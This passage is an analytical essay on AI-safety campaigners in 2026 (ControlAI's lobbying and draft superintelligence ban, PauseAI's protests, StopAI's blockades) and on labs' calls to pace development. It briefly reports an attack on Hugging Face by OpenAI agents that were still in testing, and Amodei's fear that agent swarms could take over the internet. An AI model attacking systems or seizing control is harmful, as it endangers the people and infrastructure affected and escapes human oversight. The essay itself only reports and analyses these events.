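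Researchers at the labs can reply that they need access to the strongest models to learn how to align them. Belrose made the same argument against a pause. Some of these researchers accept much of the campaigners' case. One safety researcher at DeepMind wrote in July 2026 that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters", a view close to MIRI's. He concluded that the world needs the option to slow down, and he stayed at DeepMind.

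They can also point to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about slowing AI development that more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed in July 2026. An early count in thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, found 546 signatures from Anthropic, or 9.8 percent of its staff, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. If every worried researcher had refused to work at a lab, there would have been no letter. A campaigner could answer that nine in ten Anthropic employees didn't sign it, and that those who did kept working there.

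Leaving a lab can also have a large effect. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 frightened far more people than any paper he might have written there. But reporters listened to him because he had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, so this kind of influence depends on having joined a lab first. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research, had already resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", though AI was only one of several crises that worried him.

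### The labs start to ask for a slower pace

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its voluntary pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company without such a lead is under the most pressure to cut corners, so that is when the pledge would have mattered most. Amodei wrote that November that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a much weaker promise, because it depends on the company changing its mind about its own business.

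In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI. Headlines around the world described this as a call for a pause. Internet Governance Project (2026) criticised the company for trying to revive the idea, while ControlAI complained that Anthropic hadn't called for a pause. ControlAI was right about the wording, and Anthropic's Clark told CNN, "We're going to keep building it."

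ControlAI's Alex Amadori also objected to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published the same month, replying that governments have to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment. The attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later supported his argument, because it involved agents that OpenAI was still testing and had not yet deployed.

That attack changed what the labs were willing to say. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better individually by not cooperating. Here, every company might prefer that they all slow down, but none wants to slow down alone.

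"Pacing the Frontier", which appeared at the end of July, described the same problem. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. One OpenAI researcher who signed said the world might urgently want "an indefinite ban on AI development", which is close to what StopAI demands, while another said he wasn't in favour of stopping.

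Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was decent by the standards of 2024 but "still softpedaling". He objected that it opens by saying a good future isn't guaranteed, when experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or more than 90 percent. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. His comparison applies equally to someone who accepts the low end of the range. thezvi, who endorsed the letter, thought its vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile, because stronger wording would have put off many of the people who signed.

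Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), he had been convinced by AI's growing role in building its successors and by an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He thought that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as employees, and to publish their findings unedited except for the removal of sensitive details.

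But he didn't want companies to stop training models, and he wanted them to slow down only as much as America's lead over China allowed. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him about the pace. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that the investor David Sacks questioned his motives, and WLRN reported that President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". So ControlAI was not alone in suspecting that the companies' warnings served their own interests.

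### Did the campaigners soften?

In June, ControlAI had predicted that Amodei might oppose a pause less openly and that little would change in practice. Neither prediction was quite right. On 30 November, Amodei wrote as openly as ever that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". But Anthropic did change its practices. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

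Amodei now wanted the law to let officials block the training of a dangerous model as well as its release. This answered half of Amadori's complaint from June. Amadori had also argued that the restrictions have to be global, but Amodei was proposing an American law.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated what the delays would achieve, using a model from his AI forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. He estimated that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. If the company kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, while the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed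 would delay it by about two months. All of these estimates are midpoints of very wide ranges.

Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would try hard to negotiate an international deal, which is close to PauseAI's position. Amodei's plan makes more sense if a few extra months of careful work could remove most of the danger, but it makes very little sense to someone who believes doom is nearly certain.

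The timing also gave sceptics a reason to doubt Amodei's sincerity. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing on 19 November, eleven days before the essay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A newly listed company takes a risk with its investors when it delays its next product, which suggests that Amodei was sincere. But a delay that loses only a few days of progress isn't a large sacrifice, and the laws he proposed would apply to his competitors too.

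The campaigners didn't soften their demands in response to the labs' September statements. Andrea Miotti's article that month was headed "We must ban it", and PauseAI UK was still marching in November. Maxime Fournes did become more hopeful in September, but he credited the public's alarm. By StopAI's reasoning, a slower pace is barely an improvement because it only delays the disaster. PauseAI has more reason to welcome the statements, because the labs wouldn't discuss its demands in 2023, and three years later Amodei was proposing a law that could stop a training run.

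## Why did ControlAI choose lobbying, and what has it achieved?

ControlAI chose lobbying because it thinks that only governments can stop superintelligence, and that most politicians would want to if someone explained the danger to them. By September 2026 it had more than 125 supporters in Britain's legislatures, and one of them had introduced a ban that ControlAI wrote. None of its proposals had become law.

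### The plan

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* dates from March 2025, according to a copy of the group's campaign list on Longterm Wiki. Under the plan, campaigners first write policies against superintelligence and the technologies that could lead to it. They then explain the danger to everyone involved in the democratic process, including civil servants and journalists, and ask each of them to take a position. ControlAI hopes that countries will then pass their own bans and press for a treaty.

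In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour work backwards from that treaty. Ministers and officials negotiate treaties, but they seldom take bold positions on their own. Colleagues, relatives, the news, opinion polls and legislators all influence them. ControlAI wants the warning to reach them from many directions at once, because they could easily ignore a demand from one small faction.

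It also wants people to worry about extinction in particular. A ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and Miotti and colleagues expect that people who only vaguely dislike AI would settle for a half-measure once they realized this.

ControlAI runs the campaign like a sales department. Staff contact lawmakers, brief them, ask them to sign a statement, and then encourage them to speak publicly and propose laws. They count how many lawmakers reach each stage, so even a new graduate can take one of the numbers and "make it go up". A speech counts only if it mentions extinction or preventing superintelligence. ControlAI considers staff time spent on job losses or autonomous weapons a failure.

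### How lobbying follows from its beliefs

ControlAI thinks companies could build superintelligence in the next few years, which leaves little time for indirect methods. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* argues that even if evaluators such as METR proved a model dangerous, its developer could carry on. It also rejects the strategy of placing trusted people inside AI companies and governments, which it associates with Open Philanthropy, because influential jobs are limited and voters have no say in who gets them.

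A short deadline is a problem for lobbyists too, because legislatures are slow and ControlAI needs several of them to act before it can get a treaty. If superintelligence is a few years away, every stage of the plan could succeed and the treaty could still come too late.

If only states can stop superintelligence, persuading one company to behave better achieves little, and legislators are the obvious people to talk to. Someone who sees a moderate risk could agree, but Miotti's own estimate may be higher. When asked what ControlAI would do if it won, Miotti said it would celebrate, since "the most likely cause of death of the authors" would be gone. If he meant this literally, he thinks AI is more likely to kill him than cancer, which causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Britain.

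ControlAI's most doubtful assumption is that ignorance is the main obstacle. Miotti and colleagues write that "approximately no one wants to die from ASI", and they expect much less opposition than campaigners face over abortion or marijuana. But nobody wants to die in a car crash either, and most people still travel by car. A lawmaker who puts the risk at 1 percent can understand the warning and still oppose a ban. ControlAI can expect easy agreement only if most people who hear its case decide that the risk is large or that a ban would have few drawbacks.

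One reader who discussed the essay in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* called this a dispute between mistake theory and conflict theory. Mistake theorists think people support bad policies because they misunderstand something, so explaining it should help, while conflict theorists think people support those policies because they benefit from them. AI companies have a lot to lose from a ban, and Miotti himself says that Washington lobbyists received nearly $130 million for work on AI in 2025.

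In December 2025, a British technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office. The government still refused to support a ban in September 2026, and ignorance can't fully explain that. But Andy Burnham had recently become prime minister, and his advisers may not have had the same briefing.

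### The deepfake campaign

ControlAI used to campaign on other subjects. Between October 2023 and mid-2024 it ran three campaigns, including one against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. Miotti and colleagues say the deepfake campaign was sincere and that they are proud of it, but since the end of 2024 they have worked only on the risk of human extinction from AI.

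They cite the environmental movement as a warning. It welcomed anyone with good feelings about the environment, they say, and ended up opposing nuclear power, which would have helped with climate change. By the same reasoning, a broad movement against AI might win laws on deepfakes but none on superintelligence. Miotti also doesn't want to strengthen a general anti-technology movement. If such a movement helped pass the ban and then campaigned against other technologies, he would consider that a bad outcome, though better than extinction.

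ControlAI dropped the subject of deepfakes but may still benefit from it. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, says sexualised deepfakes made some of them doubt whether existing law was adequate and want to know more about AI.

### What happens in a briefing

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians García Martínez met between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used ChatGPT only for simple tasks, if at all. One staffer told her that it was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" MPs typically have three to five staff, who are busy with constituents' problems and have little time to read about AI. These are one lobbyist's impressions, but they support ControlAI's claim that legislators know little about AI.

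She begins with the one-sentence statement of 2023 and its list of signatories. If she began by saying that AI could kill everyone, a lawmaker would ask her to prove it, and she doesn't have the authority of a famous scientist. Some lawmakers are surprised to find the heads of the AI companies on the list, and she then explains what worries those executives. If a lawmaker suspects the executives of hype, she points to Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak out.

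One objection she heard was about corporate governance rather than technology. A parliamentarian told her that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. She suggests asking people who say this whether boards always work perfectly.

Halfway through the explanation, another asked what they could do about the danger. García Martínez now mentions possible next steps earlier in the meeting, much as Meindertsma suggested doing with the public.

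### What the supporters signed

When ControlAI showed its own statement to some MPs and staffers, they wrongly predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reported that the number of supporters passed 100 in December 2025. They included Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary.

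However, the statement is milder than ControlAI's own position. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. They don't give their own view of the risk of extinction or ask for a ban. By ControlAI's standards, binding regulation could easily be a half-measure. García Martínez treats the statement as a first step, after which she can talk to supporters about a ban.

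García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten supporters were the hardest to get. The number then rose steadily to between 40 and 50, after which supporters began introducing colleagues. She writes that the message was "spreading faster and faster" by early 2026.

The signatures don't show this. ControlAI gained its first 100 supporters in about 12 to 15 months, depending on when the campaign began, or six to eight a month. It had 125 by 5 May 2026, so it gained only about five a month after December. Staff may have spent more time getting existing supporters to speak, and the first people to sign may also have been the easiest to persuade.

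Thirty-two of those 125 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures and could not vote on a bill at Westminster. The other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs, or 7 percent of the Commons.

### Debates and an amendment

ControlAI says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. Lord Fairfax secured the debate on 8 January, in which the opening speaker named extinction as a risk of superintelligence and feared there might be only about five years to prevent it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 29 January, a speaker pointed to Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility treatment, which had proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos long before scientists could keep embryos alive that long (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The limit is a good precedent for regulating something that doesn't exist yet,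 though an embryo's age is much easier to check than whether an AI is superintelligent.

Debates like these make ministers reply in public but don't oblige them to act. ControlAI wasn't the only group helping with them. The MP who opened a debate on AI that December thanked Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for helping to prepare it (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

On 18 March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment, NC12, to a government cybersecurity bill. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and required a report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* said this could be the first time any law defined superintelligence.

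Anyone worried about cyberattacks could support NC12 without believing that AI would cause human extinction, and NC12 wouldn't have stopped a company from developing anything. The government later rejected the idea of a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons for a full ban on superintelligence. ControlAI had written the bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain, with fines or prison for offenders. It would also require the government to monitor and restrict "precursors" to superintelligence and seek a worldwide ban.

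The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security because it can subvert or displace the "relevant human authorities", according to the text quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Nobody could safely test a finished system for this ability, so much would depend on the rules for precursors. The definition doesn't mention extinction. Sobel also argued from sovereignty, telling MPs that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

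This was a private member's bill, meaning an MP introduced it rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* says that such bills very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time and they lack the government's support. MPs often introduce them to draw attention to a subject. ControlAI thinks the main problem is a lack of awareness, so even a bill that won't pass is useful to it.

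On the day Sobel introduced the bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was considering narrower measures against risks to national security. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's longer list of signatures, because it names a specific bill. The second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, was due on 13 November, but Mondaq didn't expect the bill to get much further.

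ControlAI was only partly responsible for the attention. The attack on Hugging Face had become public in July, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the same month as Sobel's speech. But when MPs became frightened, ControlAI already had a bill and a list of sympathetic lawmakers.

### Canada and the United States

ControlAI's work in Canada depends mostly on one employee, Samuel Buteau. According to ControlAI, he briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months. The group has also given evidence to two committees in each house. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour testified about extinction to the House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025, and Miotti did so in March 2026. Other witnesses at the Canadian hearings included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of MIRI. Committees can recommend laws, but the government doesn't have to follow their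 advice.

Miotti and colleagues call Canada the "best proof" that reasonably smart people can succeed with their method, because Buteau had never worked in policy. But he had spent more than ten years in AI research and had worked directly with the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. A new graduate might find it much harder to get a senator's attention.

By the spring of 2026, ControlAI's staff had met 18 members of the US Congress and briefed more than 90 congressional offices. About 30,000 people, mostly American, had used its website to send lawmakers over 200,000 messages. ControlAI also advised on the Sanders and Casar bill, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, although the sponsors didn't credit it in their announcements.

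### Is 125 signatures a lot?

In May 2026, an EA Forum user called lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied some of the data and could comment on the draft. The pair disclosed all this and invited criticism.

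They tried to choose campaigns that varied in size, subject and method. Three are hard to compare with ControlAI because Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors, and Results UK counted members of parliamentary groups over 40 years. The table shows the other five. The last column divides the number of MPs by the length of the campaign and leaves out peers and devolved legislators.

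| Campaign | Supporters | Duration | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246, including 192 MPs | 5.5 years | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 |
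| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | At most 1.4 |

ControlAI gained nearly eight supporters a month in total, about twice as many as Zero Hour. Among MPs alone, the two campaigns gained supporters at the same rate, and the People's Pledge gained them more than twice as fast. ControlAI's rate may be overstated, because García Martínez says she began asking for signatures in September 2024, three months before the comparison starts.

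ControlAI had a harder subject than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and most of the public already wanted an EU referendum when the People's Pledge began. By the pair's count, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI when ControlAI began. The Big Ask also had at least three times as many people working on Parliament as ControlAI did.

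lgonza and their co-author rate the commitment ControlAI requested from politicians as "high", the same as Zero Hour's. This seems too generous, because Zero Hour asked politicians to support a particular bill, whereas ControlAI asked them to support regulation that the governing party had already promised.

They also report that 48.5 percent of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed later signed, a figure that excludes anyone who signed without a meeting. At that rate, the 160 or so meetings would account for about 78 signatures, so more than a third of the supporters probably signed without being persuaded by a briefing. This fits García Martínez's account of support spreading between colleagues, but it weakens the claim that a single honest conversation is often enough.

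From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry or its allies and about one with ControlAI, according to the comparison. This imbalance is a serious weakness in ControlAI's plan, which needs governments to negotiate a treaty.

The pair conclude that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk. Their data can't show this, because they measured how quickly politicians signed a statement, not how much the signatures changed the risk. The Big Ask shows that signatures can lead to a law, since Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began. But nearly two-thirds of all MPs supported that campaign.

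### A 10 percent chance for $50 million

In *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, Miotti and colleagues estimate that $50 million a year would give them about a 10 percent chance of achieving an international ban, and $500 million about 30 percent. They admit these numbers come "mostly" from gut feeling. One reader asked why the higher figure was 30 percent rather than 3 or 0.3 percent, and another replied that people on the forum state gut-level probabilities all the time.

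They list six conditions for success. For example, ControlAI has to grow very fast without losing its culture, AI has to become one of the ten most important issues in the United States and two or three other big countries, and the ban has to include China or be strong enough to deter it. For the chance of meeting all six to be 10 percent, each must be about 68 percent likely given the others. If each had a 50 percent chance, the overall chance would be 1.6 percent.

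A much smaller chance could still justify the money. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent, a ban would remove 90 percent of that risk, and five years of funding at $50 million a year would raise the chance of a ban by 1 percentage point (these numbers are invented, apart from the budget). The funding would then save about 7 million lives on average, for about $35 each, before counting what people would lose under the ban. If the risk were 90 percent, the cost would fall to about $4 per life. A donor could find either figure attractive without believing in near-certain doom, but would have to believe that ControlAI can make a ban more likely at all.

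## Why did PauseAI stay within the law while StopAI broke it?

PauseAI's leaders think most people already agree with them, so they try to look like a group that a politician could safely support. StopAI's founders thought there was too little time for that approach, and they borrowed their methods from climate protest. The groups' estimates of how likely doom is explain the split less well, because some of the most pessimistic people in the debate have never joined a blockade.

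### PauseAI's rules

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* attributes the lack of a pause to competition between companies and countries, and to politicians who don't grasp the danger or how soon it could arrive. PauseAI sees two ways to get a worldwide pause. One is a treaty that a few countries start and others join, like those on blinding laser weapons and CFCs. The other uses the supply chain for AI chips. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. PauseAI thinks the whole industry would pause if any of these companies did, although chips already in data centres would still work.

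Both plans depend on persuading people in power, and blocking a door does little to persuade them. PauseAI holds protests mainly to get publicity and new members. Meindertsma has said protests are a small part of its work, and that volunteers have achieved more by emailing and meeting politicians.

Everyone who joins a PauseAI protest agrees to a code of conduct. In it, PauseAI requires them to obey the law, calls violence "the quickest way to undermine our message", and, under the rule "Action over doom", asks them to talk about solutions. PauseAI US also has its volunteers sign an agreement, according to its statement in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Its organisers consult the authorities and the building's security staff, turn away signs with images such as blood, and assign someone to keep the sidewalk clear.

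PauseAI is this careful mainly to protect its credibility. "Because our concerns are often dismissed as crazy," it tells its members, "we need to be extra careful to not look crazy." Many members of PauseAI UK had never campaigned before, and its staff think this makes the group appeal more to people who aren't very political. Those people would probably be the first to leave if protesting meant risking arrest.

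In 2026 PauseAI applied its commitment to nonviolence to how its allies talk. It cut ties with PauseAI US, and according to the discussion of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one reason it gave was that attacking people's character conflicts with nonviolence. Holly Elmore publicly condemns individuals who work at AI companies and, according to one commenter, has called for a "Nuremberg Trial" of the companies' employees. Another commenter thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as violence. Although Elmore is very confrontational, she is strict about the law and had thrown out StopAI's founders for wanting to break it.

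### Why StopAI's founders wanted to break the law

Kirchner and Reichstadter wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors and block the way out. PauseAI's leaders refused, and the two men founded StopAI.

Stop AI argues in its proposal that being wrong about timing would be tolerable if AGI takes longer than expected, but not if it arrives within a year or two. This makes sense if acting too early does little harm. But if blockades turned the public against the cause and AGI was still ten years away, acting early would have done real damage.

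StopAI's second reason is that the government has failed. In its proposal, StopAI calls the US government "tyrannical" for refusing to protect people from AI, and cites a 2023 poll in which 63 percent of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. PauseAI sees public support as a reason to lobby, but StopAI thinks the government's inaction despite that support proves that ordinary politics isn't working.

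StopAI modelled itself on Just Stop Oil, which blocked British roads to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. StopAI says Just Stop Oil won that demand with the support of far less than 1 percent of the population. But even before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party had promised to stop issuing new licences, so it is hard to tell how much the roadblocks contributed.

A high estimate of doom doesn't explain why some campaigners broke the law and others didn't. Yudkowsky has put the chance of extinction at about 100 percent, but he writes books instead of breaking the law, and StopAI has criticised him on social media. Elmore thinks an attempt to build superintelligence now would almost certainly end very badly, and she forbids lawbreaking. Reichstadter had already occupied a bridge in a protest for abortion rights before he campaigned against AI. Even a belief that AGI is imminent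 wasn't necessary, because Remmelt Ellen helped to organise StopAI's first blockade while dismissing the idea of AGI within a year.

A high p(doom) also doesn't determine which tactic someone should choose. As with the pause itself, it only raises the stakes. Someone who puts doom at 90 percent should value a helpful blockade nine times as much as someone who puts it at 10 percent, but should also be nine times as keen to avoid a harmful one. For both, the choice depends on whether they expect the blockade to help.

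Belief in doom probably affects how much people will sacrifice. StopAI's proposal says criminal records don't matter "if we're all dead", and that civil disobedience might fail but is worth trying. Someone who expected to live another 40 years might hesitate more before risking a conviction.

### PauseAI's protests

PauseAI counts a protest in Brussels on 23 May 2023 as its first, but an early list on its website also includes protests at Google DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco a few days earlier. The table shows the main protests since then, including two marches that PauseAI organised with others.

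| Date | Place | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Microsoft, Brussels | Unknown |
| 1 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Unknown |
| 12 February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Unknown |
| May 2024 | Thirteen countries | Unknown |
| February 2025 | Several countries, for the Paris AI summit | Unknown |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, London | About 300 at its peak |
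| March 2026 | San Francisco | About 200 |
| November 2026 | London | "Hundreds" |

The May 2024 protests took place shortly before an AI summit in Seoul. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) lists the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway among the countries where they were held. They showed that PauseAI had members in many places, but probably few in each. As late as spring 2025, the largest protest PauseAI UK's director could remember had drawn fewer than 50 people.

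In the summer of 2025, protesters held a mock trial outside DeepMind. One of them, Louis Bergman, had flown in from Philadelphia. He said AI would turn out "bad as in kill you and your kids" unless people acted quickly, according to Loubser in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*. The code's "Action over doom" clearly still allows some talk of doom.

PauseAI UK marched in February 2026 with Pull the Plug, which campaigns against the harms of existing AI. Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards, Transformer reported. According to PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, the marchers wanted the head of every AI company to say publicly that he would support a pause if all the others paused too and independent auditors checked. PauseAI (2026) said in its press release that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already agreed in principle.

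About 200 people marched in San Francisco the following month to ask the labs for a similar promise. Goldman reports that several groups took part, including StopAI. So StopAI's members were willing to join an ordinary march, even for a demand much weaker than the permanent ban they want.

In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's director writes that attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months. This probably overstates PauseAI's own growth, because he also says that PauseAI and Pull the Plug were equally represented in February. PauseAI's share would then have been about 150 people, still at least three times the turnout at its largest protest a year or so earlier.

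The director hopes for a march of a million people in London. If attendance doubled every seven months from 300, it would reach a million in almost seven years, at the end of 2032, and many of the marchers expect superintelligence well before that. But he doesn't expect growth to be so smooth. In his most hopeful scenario, an AI catastrophe that people survive suddenly brings millions into the movement.

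The November 2026 march was a partial test of this idea, since it followed the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. If attendance had doubled every seven months, about 700 people would have marched, which is consistent with the "hundreds" that Yeni Şafak reported. Sign-ups had surged, but the scares of that summer didn't draw thousands of marchers.

### What happened to the extinction message?

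Many of the February marchers in London had come for other reasons. They often brought up data centres and water use. An illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". One speaker talked about the power of big technology companies and hardly mentioned AI. A musician suggested licensing legitimate uses of AI, which would do little to stop a company from training a superintelligence.

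Maxime Fournes told the crowd that they disagreed about many things but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down", which is weaker than a pause. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies to decide how people develop AI, and an assembly could easily decide to continue.

PauseAI has made this breadth a policy. One of its stated values is "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires", meaning that members can worry about anything as long as they want a pause. PauseAI UK's staff think job losses and autonomous weapons are easier to imagine than extinction, and call them a "good stepping stone" towards worrying about it. They also think the group's name keeps it from watering down its demand. *You should come to the AI protest*, a call to join a march for a conditional pause, similarly argued that people worried about water or child safety would be there, but that the march itself was about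 catastrophic risk and human labour losing its value.

In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. He said his group works to keep its message to politicians focused on extinction. A reader replied that he had seen something quite different from PauseAI in Britain.

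Another reader passed on a more serious worry, that skilled politicians or companies could take over a movement of people who are angry about AI for many reasons. One of his examples was the US Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to protect the public from the railroads but may have helped them suppress competition. AI companies could similarly set up a safety body that stopped everyone's research except their own. One of the post's authors replied that a clear demand and careful training of members would make this harder. But a clear demand helps only if members care about it, and someone who joined over copyright might be satisfied with a copyright law.

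StopAI has also moved away from talking only about extinction. Morgan reports that Matthew Hall, whom members elected as a leader in autumn 2025, said that when people get too scared "they just kind of shut down". Kirchner seems to have seen this as a retreat, and the dispute came shortly before he disappeared. The two groups had split over tactics, but both ended up with much the same problem of how to talk about extinction to people who have other concerns.

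### StopAI's blockades

StopAI planned to begin a series of blockades at noon on 21 October 2024. Members would sit in front of the gate of OpenAI's office and wait for the police to arrest them. After each release they would return and repeat the blockade, until a court kept them in custody. They would then argue at trial that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. If a jury agreed, they hoped to be free to go on blocking AI companies.

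Ellen set out this plan in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. He expected a small group to be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and to draw public attention, but thought stopping AI development would take help from many other communities. This is far more modest than the claim in StopAI's proposal that a small group could "very easily" stop it. It is also more realistic, because people can still train AI models when an entrance is blocked.

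A reader sympathetic to the cause told him the press release would hurt it, because stating a 99 percent chance of extinction as fact would make StopAI come across as "an easily dismissible crank". So belief in near-certain doom may have made the blockade harder to explain, even if it made the protesters more willing to go to jail.

In February 2025, police arrested three StopAI protesters, including Reichstadter, after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's office. That month a StopAI protester also climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the chair of the trust that oversees Anthropic a murderer, according to Transformer. In April another protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, who has himself warned about extinction. PauseAI would be unlikely to target such an event, because it needs scientists like Bengio to persuade politicians.

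In November, an investigator from the public defender's office walked onto a San Francisco stage to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena for the trial over the blockades. Wynd Kaufmyn was a defendant in that trial. StopAI claimed credit for the subpoena on social media. In early December, Reichstadter, who was no longer a member of StopAI, went to jail for allegedly ignoring a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

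### Does breaking the law work?

StopAI's proposal relies on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent ones succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign had failed if at least 3.5 percent of the population actively took part at the campaign's peak. StopAI wants to reach that share in the United States, about 12 million people.

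The campaigns in this research were trying to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or win independence, and none was trying to get a democratic government to regulate an industry. StopAI partly addresses this difference by calling the government tyrannical, but getting a law passed is a different task from removing a dictator. It may well be easier in some ways, since the government can give in and stay in power.

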